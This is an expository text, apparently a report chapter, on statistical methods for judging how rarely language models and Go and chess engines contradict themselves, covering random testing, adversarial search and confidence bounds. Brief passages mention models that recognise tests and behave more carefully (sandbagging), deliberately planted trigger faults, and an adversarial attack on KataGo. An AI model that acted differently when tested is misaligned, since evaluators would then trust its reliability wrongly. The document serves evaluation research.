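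The adversary learned by playing against its target. Fluri and colleagues class this as a white-box attack, and it took a lot of computing even with this favourable access. Pelrine then learned one of the adversary's strategies by studying its games. *Human games* reports that Pelrine used it against KataGo without further help from a computer, even when KataGo examined 100,000 positions per move. Pelrine also used it against Leela Zero, another Go program.

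Neither more search nor a newer network protected KataGo. The version that lost while searching 100,000 positions was a new one, trained for a tournament and probably at least as strong as the one before. By contrast, Leela's contradictions became steadily less common as it searched more. A fault that becomes rarer in random samples may be quite different from one that an adversary can exploit.

This case shows that a system far stronger than any human can have a serious weakness that a determined search will expose. It doesn't measure how much better optimization is than random sampling, because it has no random baseline with the same computing budget. Losing a game isn't a contradiction, but Fluri and colleagues note that other researchers found errors in Go programs by comparing boards that should be equivalent.

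The adversary also produced a strategy that a person could learn and reuse on other programs, which is far more useful than one losing position. For contradictions, the equivalent would be a type of question that reliably exposes a fault. A search that found one could be worthwhile even if it took thousands of times as much effort as an ordinary test, because testers could then try the same type of question on every new model.

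### When each method wins

Random sampling is the better choice when violations are common enough to appear within the budget, and it also estimates the failure rate. With 1,500 trials, it has at least a 95% chance of finding a violation if the failure rate is 0.2% or higher. An optimizer can still find more violations at those rates, but it may need extra calls and will probably find a narrower range of them.

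Some input spaces have so few features to change that testers can try most of the useful combinations directly and don't need an optimizer, even for a strong model. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For each suspect, they created ten clearly better or worse records by changing the number of earlier crimes or the seriousness of the latest one. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

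When failures are too rare for random sampling to find, whether optimization helps depends on the violation score. Speed changes gradually, so a score can guide a search toward the 120 limit, but the scores for gear rules are flat. On the four gear rules in the competition, ForeSee needed an average of 34, 51, 1.3 and 40 simulations, compared with 21, 74, 1.5 and 48 for random sampling. Flat scores probably explain part of why ForeSee did little better, but failures on these rules were also common, so there was less to gain. Rules with both flat scores and rare failures are harder to test, because an optimizer has no more guidance than random sampling.

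Before choosing a method, a tester can draw 1,000 sets at random and record their signed violation scores. If several are violations, the tester can find more and measure their rate by continuing to sample at random. If none are, but the scores vary and some come close to zero, an optimizer can use the differences in score to guide its search. The 1,000 sets can serve as its first population, so the pilot adds almost no effort. If nearly all the scores are the same, the tester would do better to ask a language model for suggestions or to spread the tests across different kinds of question.

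Access to the model's internals can also raise the chance of finding a violation, as the attention weights did in the human-rights experiment. The Go adversary needed both access to its target and a lot of computing power. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually have neither, so a language model that proposes questions may be their most practical substitute.

Fluri and colleagues expect that contradictions in stronger models may become so rare that only a guided search can find them, but they say it is unclear whether even that could find the important ones efficiently. The competition supports both points. Good optimizers found failures that random sampling missed in 15,000 simulations, but none of these optimizers found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement.

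## What a search that found nothing says about the failure rate

Testers call a search that finds no violation a null result. The model may still contradict itself at some rate, the residual failure rate, and the tester needs to know how high that rate could be. After n random draws with no violation, the rule of three puts it below about 3/n. This formula can be badly wrong after an optimizer's search, as one result from the 2026 falsification competition shows.

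Khandait and colleagues report that ForeSee, the tool based on tree search, found no violations of the pacemaker's requirement in ten runs. If every run used its full budget of 1,500 simulations, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 5,000. But random sampling found a violation of the same requirement in six of its ten runs. Counting 1,500 simulations for each run that found none, that is six violations in about 9,500 simulations, or one in 1,600, which is about three times the supposed limit. If ForeSee's 15,000 simulations had been random draws at that rate, they would have included about nine violations.

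The rule of three assumes that the tester drew every set from the input distribution, and did so independently. An optimizer breaks both assumptions. It concentrates on sets that resemble its earlier high scorers, so it may try thousands of variations on one election question and hardly any questions about sport. If the model contradicts itself only on sport, the search could run for months, find nothing, and provide no evidence about the failure rate.

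A null result from a search can also be much stronger evidence than the rule of three implies. Suppose a search of 50,000 trials usually finds a contradiction that occurs once in ten million sets. Random sampling with 50,000 draws would have only a 0.5% chance of finding it. The tester can't tell from the number of trials alone whether the rule overstates or understates the evidence, but can still apply it to any trials that were random, such as the first population of a genetic algorithm. If 1,000 such trials find nothing, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate.

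### The sceptics' case

Some reliability engineers doubt that even perfect random testing can establish very low failure rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. The requirement is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

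They assumed that software fails at a constant but unknown rate, and described an observer's beliefs about that rate by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of running for another t hours without one is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

For an observer who starts with no information, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of testing without a failure. Likewise, after a million clean random question sets, this observer should give the model a 50% chance of getting through another million and a 20% chance of getting through another four million.

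Stronger prior beliefs help, but then nearly all the support for the conclusion comes from them and not from the test. When a is 1, the software has an even chance of surviving for b + t₀ hours. To claim a million hours after a test of 1,000, the observer needs b to be 999,000, which amounts to believing the claim before the test began.

Even when developers fix each fault they find, the expected time to the next failure can be much shorter than the time already spent testing. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems,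 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion. For a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that a single test unit would run for over a million years before its first expected failure, and 10,000 units for 114 years. But they also identified an exception. The expected testing time is about

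RKt/P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in real use, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the acceptable chance of failure. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs the million years. If the system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough.

Butler and Finelli thought this exception had little practical value, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check the answers. Both objections are weaker for a language model, because testers can run many copies at once and a consistency check gives an immediate result. Suppose a model handles ten important question sets a day and should have at most a 1% chance of a contradiction in a year. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1.1 million clean sets. At 30 seconds per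 set, 100 copies would finish in about four days. A model that handles ten million sets a day would need about a trillion clean sets for the same standard. The sceptics are therefore right about models in mass use, but random testing may be enough for a model with few, carefully specified uses.

### Treating a whole search as one trial

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a way to interpret searches that find nothing. It covers red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, but the reasoning also applies to contradictions. An expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each question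 as a separate trial.

The tester compares two possibilities, that the model has a fault of a certain kind and that it doesn't. Let q₁ be the probability that one search campaign reports a violation if the fault is there, and q₀ the probability that it reports one anyway. After n independent campaigns with null results,

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The tester measures q₁ by running the search on a positive control, a model with a known or planted fault. Suppose the search finds a planted fault nine times in ten, so q₁ is 0.9, and never reports a fault in a model without one, so q₀ is 0. The tester then runs the search once on the real model and finds nothing.

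1. The tester began with even odds of such a fault, or 1 to 1.
2. The null result multiplies the odds by 0.1/1, or 0.1.
3. The odds are now 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

This result depends heavily on natural faults being as easy to find as the planted one. The table shows the probability that remains if they are harder to find.

| Chance that the search finds a natural fault | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
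|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 45% | 35% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 47% | 9.1% |

Planted faults may well be easier to find than natural ones. A model trained to contradict itself whenever a question mentions Peru has a simple fault with a clear trigger, while a natural fault may appear only with an odd combination of wording and subject. A better control might be an older model with a natural contradiction that the developers have since fixed. The coordination fault that developers already knew about in ACAS X served as this kind of control.

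Ten control runs are also too few to measure q₁ well. With nine successes in ten, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is at the lower end, the 9% becomes 31%. To be 95% confident that a search finds at least 90% of such faults, a tester needs 29 successes in 29 attempts. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

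The value of q₀ matters just as much when the question is whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low, since an acceptable model may still contradict itself occasionally. Kaur compares two hypothetical procedures that both succeed on 90% of bad models. One also succeeds on 10% of acceptable models, so a null result cuts the odds that the model is bad by a factor of nine. The other succeeds on 85% of acceptable models, so a null result cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A very powerful optimizer could have this weakness, because if it finds a contradiction in nearly every model, one failed run is mostly due to bad luck.

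A random test fits the same formula, with each prompt as a trial and the two possible failure rates in place of q₁ and q₀. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds tenfold between a given failure rate and half that rate. It takes 458 when the higher rate is 1%, and 460,514 when it is one in 100,000. If a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The search that cuts the odds ninefold in one campaign does as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts would to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

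Kaur also rejects the view that clean results on safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Their value as evidence depends on how rare the failures in question are. On a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. Even a single failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and a single failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher one.

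The campaign method estimates the probability that a fault exists, not how often the model fails. Testers can connect the two by planting faults of different rarity. Suppose a search finds 95% of planted faults that affect one set in 10,000, but only 30% of those that affect one in ten million. If each type of fault had even odds of existing before the search, finding nothing leaves a 5% chance that the more common type exists and a 41% chance that the rarer type does.

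A danger specific to AI is that the target model may recognize the search as a test and behave more carefully while the control model doesn't, which would make the measured q₁ too high. Kaur considers this the most serious form sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, could take within the framework.

### Good-Turing estimates from fuzzing

Software security has a similar problem. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of generated inputs to other software to look for faults. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the researcher decided when to stop mostly from experience.

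Böhme's solution comes from ecology. A biologist who has caught thousands of insects can estimate how many species remain undiscovered from the number caught only once. In software, the species are types of behaviour, such as the path an input takes through a program. If f₁ types have appeared exactly once in n tests, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next test will show a new type is

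f₁/n.

Of the n inputs tested, f₁ are the only ones of their type. Each of these would have been new if it had come last, so f₁/n estimates the chance that the next input will be of a new type. An error that no test has yet exposed would also count as a new type, so the chance of an error on the next test can't exceed the chance of a new type.

For contradictions, a tester could classify each set by its subject, its wording and a rounded violation score, and treat any violation as a type of its own. Suppose that 100,000 random sets produce no violations and 40 types that appear once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next set is of a new type is then 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%. The rule of three gives a smaller upper limit on the violation rate, 0.003%, because it uses the fact that none of the sets was a violation, while the Good-Turing figure covers every kind of new behaviour.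 The rule of three is therefore usually the better choice for random tests. Good-Turing can also be too low when the categories are coarse. If every type has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though the model may still produce violations.

Its advantage is that it can forecast what more testing would achieve. If f₂ types have appeared exactly twice, a common estimate of the number still unseen is f₀ = f₁²/(2f₂). After m further tests, the chance of something new should fall to about

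(f₁/n) × [nf₀/(nf₀ + f₁)]ᵐ⁺¹.

With 20 types seen twice, f₀ is 40, and another 100,000 tests should reduce the estimate from 0.04% to about 0.015%. A tester can then decide whether that reduction justifies running the extra tests.

The formulas assume independent tests from a fixed distribution, but many fuzzers adapt as they run. For example, the fuzzer AFL keeps inputs that reach new parts of a program and mutates them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) ran AFL on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates became more accurate as testing continued, despite this bias. This is encouraging for fuzzers that seek variety, but the estimates predict what the fuzzer will discover next, and a user's inputs may be quite different from the fuzzer's.

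An optimizer that favors high scores could bias the estimate much more. Suppose its last 50,000 trials are small variations of one election question. Nearly all the results fall into types already found, so n rises while f₁ hardly changes. The estimate falls by a third, even though the search has still produced almost no information about sport. Böhme discusses possible corrections for adaptive bias, but a simpler safeguard is to mix random trials into the search and calculate the estimate from those alone.

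Another objection is that software doesn't behave smoothly. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and infer how it will behave at loads in between, but changing one character of input can make a program take a completely different path. Böhme replies that the ecological methods don't assume smoothness, and that typical programs are unlike the contrived ones in which a single condition hides a fault from almost every input. A hidden trigger in a model would be such a condition. The estimate could still be right on a fixed distribution, because the trigger would rarely occur, but it wouldn't be reliable if real users supplied the trigger more often than the tests did.

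### Conservative Bayesian inference

The observer in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation treats every failure rate as possible but gives no special weight to a rate of exactly zero. Conservative Bayesian inference gives zero its own prior probability, θ, which is the probability that the system has no fault of the relevant kind. The tester states only θ and doesn't have to say how likely each nonzero failure rate is. The method then uses whichever probabilities for those rates would make the conclusion worst.

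Suppose the system, if faulty, has a failure rate of x. After n clean random sets, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

(1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ[1 − (1 − x)ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ].

The conservative answer is the largest value of this expression for any x. Spreading the remaining probability over several failure rates can't give a worse answer than putting it all on the single worst rate. That rate is low enough that the tests could plausibly have missed it, but high enough that future users could encounter it. When θ is 50% and m equals n, it is about 0.9/n. The table gives the resulting guarantees for large n.

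| Prior chance of no fault | Chance that the next n uses are clean | Chance that the next 4n uses are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least 48% | At least 23% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 67% |
| 90% | At least 97% | At least 94% |

The observer with no information would say 50% and 20%. An even chance that the model doesn't have the fault therefore makes a large difference, and the difference grows with the length of use, because a model without the fault will never fail in that way. However long the model is used, its chance of never failing is at least θ.

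But testing can't establish θ. If the possible failure rates include extremely small ones, no finite number of clean tests can guarantee a probability of perfection higher than the tester's starting figure. The tester needs some other reason to believe in perfection. Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's record provides little support. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is about 92%, and even this assumes the new project is like the old ones.

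For a large language model and a broad consistency check, θ should be close to zero. Even Leela, which has a much narrower task, contradicts itself. The method is more useful when a system's design rules out a contradiction. For example, a program could ask a model for the probability of an event and subtract it from 1 to get the probability of the opposite. Only a bug in the program could then break the negation check. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a related method. It separates a system's true failure probability, which may be unknown, from the probability that an assessor can justify, and relies on an architecture that reduces the second to simple arithmetic.

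A search could also help justify θ. In the earlier example, a null result raised the chance of no fault from 50% to 91%. Using 91% as θ raises the guarantee for the next n uses from 83% to about 98%. This works only if the search finds the rarest faults as reliably as the planted fault. If it finds mainly common ones, it adds little to the random tests, which would have found them anyway.

### Modelling the region that the search missed

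Some falsification tools try to calculate what could remain in the inputs they haven't tried. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, developed such a tool because ordinary falsification gives no guarantee when its budget runs out, which limits its use in certification. Part-X divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and runs some simulations in each. It then fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness scores in each box, so every untried input x has a predicted score Ŷ(x) and a standard error s(x). The tool classifies a box as safe if

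the smallest value of Ŷ(x) − z × s(x) in the box is above zero,

where z sets the level of confidence. For example, with a z of 1.96, a predicted clearance of 60 feet and a standard error of 20 feet give 21 feet, which counts as safe. If the standard error is 40 feet, the result is −18 feet, so the box needs more tests or a further split. Boxes where even the optimistic prediction is below zero count as violating. At the end, Part-X estimates the share of the whole space that violates the requirement.

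The guarantee depends on the Gaussian processes. Pedrielli and colleagues require only that the score be locally continuous, so it can jump in some places if it varies smoothly between them. They also assume a deterministic system whose inputs are numbers within fixed ranges. The share of the input space that produces failures equals the failure rate only if users choose every part of that space equally often.

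Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition that supplied such guarantees, as 95% confidence limits on the violating share. Khandait and colleagues publish the limits but don't analyse them in depth. Random sampling allows a rough check, because the fraction of uniform random inputs that break a requirement should match its violating share. The table uses the fixed input format and counts 1,500 simulations for each unsuccessful random run.

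| Requirement | Rate from random sampling | Part-X's 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| The pacemaker keeps its number of beats within limits | 0.06% | 0 to 0.34% |
| The last two cars in a line stay within 40 of each other | 6% | 28% to 89% |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 0.2% | 3.4% to 20% |
| A car that shifts into second gear stays there for 2.5 seconds | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
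| Neighbouring cars stay more than 7.5 apart | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |
| The last two cars keep returning to a gap of at least 8 | Below 0.02% | 0 to 0 |

Only the pacemaker's limits clearly contain the random estimate. Two sets of limits are far too high, which would at least make a tester cautious. The zeros are more worrying. Part-X gave an upper limit of zero for the second-gear rule and the rule about neighbouring cars, even though it found violations of both in all ten runs. It found no violations of the last rule in the table, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found them in eight of ten runs. A tester who had only Part-X's result for that rule would have been misled by both the null result and the apparent guarantee of safety.

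The number of dimensions may be part of the explanation. The car model takes a throttle and a brake setting in each of 20 periods, or 40 numbers. Halving the range of every number once would create about a trillion boxes, and Part-X had 2,000 simulations. Most of the confidence in its results for untried inputs therefore has to come from the assumption that the score varies smoothly.

The method is hard to apply to free text, but it could work for a question template with a few numerical slots, such as an inflation threshold and a year, if the model doesn't round its answers heavily. A tester should first try it on a template small enough to check exhaustively and see whether the 95% limits contain the true share about 95% of the time.

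### Correlated trials and shared blind spots

Tests may depend on one another even without an optimizer. Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same few templates, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 sets from 1,000 templates, with 100 sets per template and a correlation of 0.1. Dividing by 10.9 leaves about 9,200 effective tests, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 0.003% to 0.033%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. A fuller calculation that lets the failure rate vary from template to template (a beta-binomial model) gives about 0.013%, still four times the uncorrected limit.

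Reports often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported problems on four of 328 prompts after sampling five answers to each. Readers can calculate the rate of problems per prompt from this count, but not the rate per answer, which matters because users receive individual answers.

A condition that stays fixed throughout a test causes a more serious problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which an AI agent fails every attempt at the steps of a dangerous task. In one of its examples, a hidden condition, present with probability r, makes every attempt in a campaign succeed. The probability of two successes in a row is then r, whereas independent attempts would give r². Similarly, if one system prompt in 50 makes a model contradict itself, a tester who runs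 100,000 question sets under a single system prompt chosen at random has a 98% chance of a null result, because for this fault all the question sets together amount to one trial.

Their certificates also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the audit. They call this the transport assumption, and the audit doesn't test it. To show how much the certificates also depend on the way people use the system, they reanalyse a published record of 40 failed attempts, ten at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports a limit of 1% on the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts.

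Running several different searches can strengthen a null result if they miss faults independently. If three such searches each find 90% of faults, all three will miss only one fault in 1,000. Engineers once hoped for a similar gain from having separate teams write versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate that if three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

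But versions written separately don't fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that diversity makes software somewhat more reliable than a single version, but that assuming independence would greatly exaggerate the gain. The same is probably true of searches. Suppose 90% of faults give some warning through the violation score and every search finds them, while the other 10% give no warning and no search finds them. Three searches together then miss 10% of faults, the same as one search.

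Butler and Finelli also point out that experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, testers would have to show that any two versions fail together less often than that, which takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly. Independence is easier to check for searches, because they miss faults much more often. A tester can plant 100 different faults, run all three searches on each, and count how many faults escape every search. If none do, the rule of three puts the combined miss rate below 3%. Showing that the rate is as low as the one in 1,000 that independence predicts would take about 3,000 planted faults.

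The planted faults should therefore differ in how much warning they give, as well as in subject and rarity. The searches should differ too. An optimizer and a gradient method that follow the same violation score may both fail to find a fault that has no near misses around it, while a language model proposing questions from its general knowledge might find it. The searches should also include random draws, which don't depend on the score.

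The table compares what a tester can conclude from a null result under each method.

| Method | What it limits or estimates | Calculation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Failure rate on the input distribution | Below 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent random draws from that distribution |
| Search as one trial | Probability that a fault of the tested kind exists | Prior odds × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ | Natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and repeated campaigns are independent |
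| Good-Turing | Chance that the next test shows new behaviour, including a violation | f₁/n | Independent tests from a fixed distribution, which adaptive searches break |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Chance of a failure in the next m uses | Worst case over all failure rates x, given θ | Evidence supports θ, and the tests are independent random draws that match future use |
| Part-X | Share of the input space that violates the requirement | Gaussian-process predictions for each box | Numerical inputs within fixed ranges and a locally continuous score that the model fits well |

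## Are the contradictions that a search finds the ones that matter?

Some of the contradictions that a search finds don't matter, because they come from faulty checks or from inputs that nobody will ever give the model. Strange inputs still deserve more attention than their rarity suggests, because others besides testers search for them. A model can also pass every check and still be wrong, especially if its developers trained it on those checks.

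### The dispute over Leela

After Fluri and colleagues published their chess results, a chess player with a similar version of Leela raised two objections online. The first was that Leela might not be superhuman when it searches only 400 to 1,600 nodes. In one of the published examples, the player's copy found the winning rook move on both the original board and its mirror image after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The second was that Leela learned from games, and random boards without pawns would hardly ever arise in a real game.

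One of the paper's authors replied that an outside test had rated a 2021 version of Leela at roughly 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000 nodes. No human has reached 2,900. On the second objection, the author pointed out that only one of the four checks used artificial boards. After a private exchange, the player agreed that Leela is almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes.

That settled the question of strength, but the genetic algorithm searched only pawnless boards, so the objection about artificial boards still applies to everything it found. For someone who uses Leela to study real games, the failures from master games matter more, even though random sampling found them. The player's point about search time also has some merit, because a contradiction that disappears after a few more seconds of search matters only to people who run shorter searches.

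The best reply is that other people and systems search too. A user who dislikes an answer may reword the question until a better one appears. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of producing a bad answer, 20 wordings have an 18% chance of producing at least one. Attackers search deliberately, as the researchers who beat KataGo did. A model that grades another system's work faces the most persistent search, because training rewards the other system for any output that the grader overrates. A fault that affects one ordinary input in a million could then become common, so a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs would be far too low.

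Some inputs that look contrived are quite normal. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b for probabilities about the next day's stock returns and added short notes from an imaginary user, which could make the forecasts about ten times as inconsistent. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one giving a gut feeling of 70%, but even notes about having had coffee or a phone battery at 70% had a significant effect. If an optimizer had found the sentence about the battery, a tester might have dismissed it as artificial, yet people often include such details.

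### Faulty checks and forecasts that change the outcome

A realistic input can still produce a false alarm if the check is unsound. Fluri and colleagues reviewed their machine-written paraphrases by hand, but they accept that some may describe a slightly different event. A check can also rely on an implication that doesn't always hold. Paleka and colleagues gave their checking model this example: if at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, will Asia have at least 3 billion residents? This is guaranteed only if the world's population, now 8 billion, stays at 6 billion or more, so a forecaster that gives the first event a slightly higher probability than the second hasn't contradicted itself.

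*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) points out that if a tester enters the wrong logical relation, a statistically valid test will refute the wrong thing. More data can't correct this mistake. Weakening a relation is safe, because it can only reduce the inconsistency the test reports. For example, if a list of election candidates may be incomplete, the tester can require their probabilities to add up to at most 1 instead of exactly 1. This check misses some contradictions, but those it finds are real.

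A forecast can also alter the event it describes. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 50%, but an 80% chance if the forecast is higher, because depositors panic. Forecasts of 10% and 80% would each be correct if published. In separate calls, a model might give the bank a 10% chance of failing and a 20% chance of surviving. These add up to 30% instead of 100%, a severe violation of the negation check, yet either answer would be accurate if depositors saw only that one.

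Fluri and colleagues say that their method doesn't handle cases where a forecast influences the outcome, because it questions separate copies of the model and doesn't allow for several different forecasts each being self-fulfilling. They note that the test itself can influence the outcome, since people may reject a recommended decision if the model's answers about it were inconsistent. A tester can avoid most of the problem by choosing events that forecasts hardly influence, such as sports records, or by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Neither solution helps much with a model used mainly to advise on decisions.

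### Does consistency go with accuracy?

A perfectly consistent model can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts never contradict one another, so no search would find a violation.

More surprisingly, a forecaster can also be calibrated but inconsistent. Kato describes one that always knows whether an event will happen and gives it a probability of 0 or 1, but always gives the opposite event a probability of 0.5. If the event happens half the time, both sets of answers are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Yet the two probabilities always add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Someone who asks only one of the two questions would still get calibrated answers.

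The contradiction does matter once software combines the answers. In another of Kato's examples, a company sends a message to billing if the probability that it asks for a refund is above a threshold, and to general support if the probability that it asks for something else is above the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, two answers of 0.6 would send the message to both departments, and two answers of 0.4 would send it to neither.

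Contradictions can also reveal poor calibration without correct answers to compare with. Kato calculates the smallest calibration error that could have produced a set of inconsistent answers. In tests of four models on two datasets, seven of the eight combinations qualified for the main test. Across those seven, the minimum average error implied by the contradictions ranged from 2.9 to 19.4 percentage points. The actual errors may be larger, because mistakes that are consistent with one another don't produce contradictions.

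Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy in practice, using their arbitrage score, the profit that a trader could guarantee in a market priced at the model's probabilities. A trader who moves an event's price from a to b receives log b − log a if the event happens and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't.

For the earlier forecasts of 0.7 for an event and 0.5 for its negation, the trader's best move is to change the prices to 0.604 and 0.396.

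- If the event happens, the trader loses 0.147 on the first price and gains 0.190 on the second.
- If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.277 on the first and loses 0.234 on the second.

The profit is 0.043 either way. Paleka and colleagues combined the scores from ten checks and compared the result with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

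| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Those error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. An alternative score, which measures contradictions in standard deviations, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures are imprecise because the study included at most 14 forecasters that beat random guessing, many of them the same model with a different prompt. With so few, a correlation of 0.62 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

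Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link in a later test of 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model gave separate probabilities for 14 related events on each of 100 stock-date pairs. They also scored inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee. The models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Inconsistency varied about a hundredfold between models, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Consistency may therefore help to rank forecasters that are hard to separate on accuracy. But the test covered only stock returns, and some models may have learned the outcomes in training.

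For individual answers, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that a model is more likely to be correct when its confidence in the competing answers is coherent. All three studies support consistency as a rough measure of quality. But they used ordinary questions, so they don't show that the rare contradictions an optimizer finds are signs of wider inaccuracy.

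The way a tester measures confidence can also hide contradictions. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model questions that took two steps to answer. They then supplied the answer to the first step, which should make the rest no harder. When the model stated its own confidence, it fell in only 4.9% of cases, mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, it fell in 31.0%. Sampling noise may explain some of the falls in the second measure, but a model that always claims to be certain will pass many checks without having coherent beliefs.

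### Training and prompting against known checks

Developers who remove the contradictions that testers find may leave the underlying fault in place. Fluri and colleagues tested this with prompting, as a simple substitute for training. They told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

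Each of those increases is only about five more question sets, so both could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo also got worse on paraphrases with this prompt, but it improved on Bayes' rule. The results show that fixing one check doesn't necessarily fix the others, but they are weak evidence that it makes the others worse.

The improvement on negation may have come mostly from the model just making its probabilities add up. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* warns that a model can do this when it sees all the options together. Similarly, when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 stock questions in one prompt, gpt-oss-120b's inconsistency almost disappeared. The model was still inconsistent when it answered the questions separately, as it would for users who each ask one.

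Paleka and colleagues provide better evidence on checks that developers haven't targeted. Their forecaster queries GPT-4o mini on a question and some related questions, then returns the probability that the trader in the betting market would choose. One version was built around negation and another around the expected-evidence rule: the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely B is. The table gives the share of news-question sets that failed each check before and after four rounds of correction.

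| Measure | Original | Corrected with negation | Corrected with expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 18% |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Both of two events | 20% | 65% | 5% |
| Conditional probability | 88% | 96% | 87% |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 85% | 93% | 74% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.173 |

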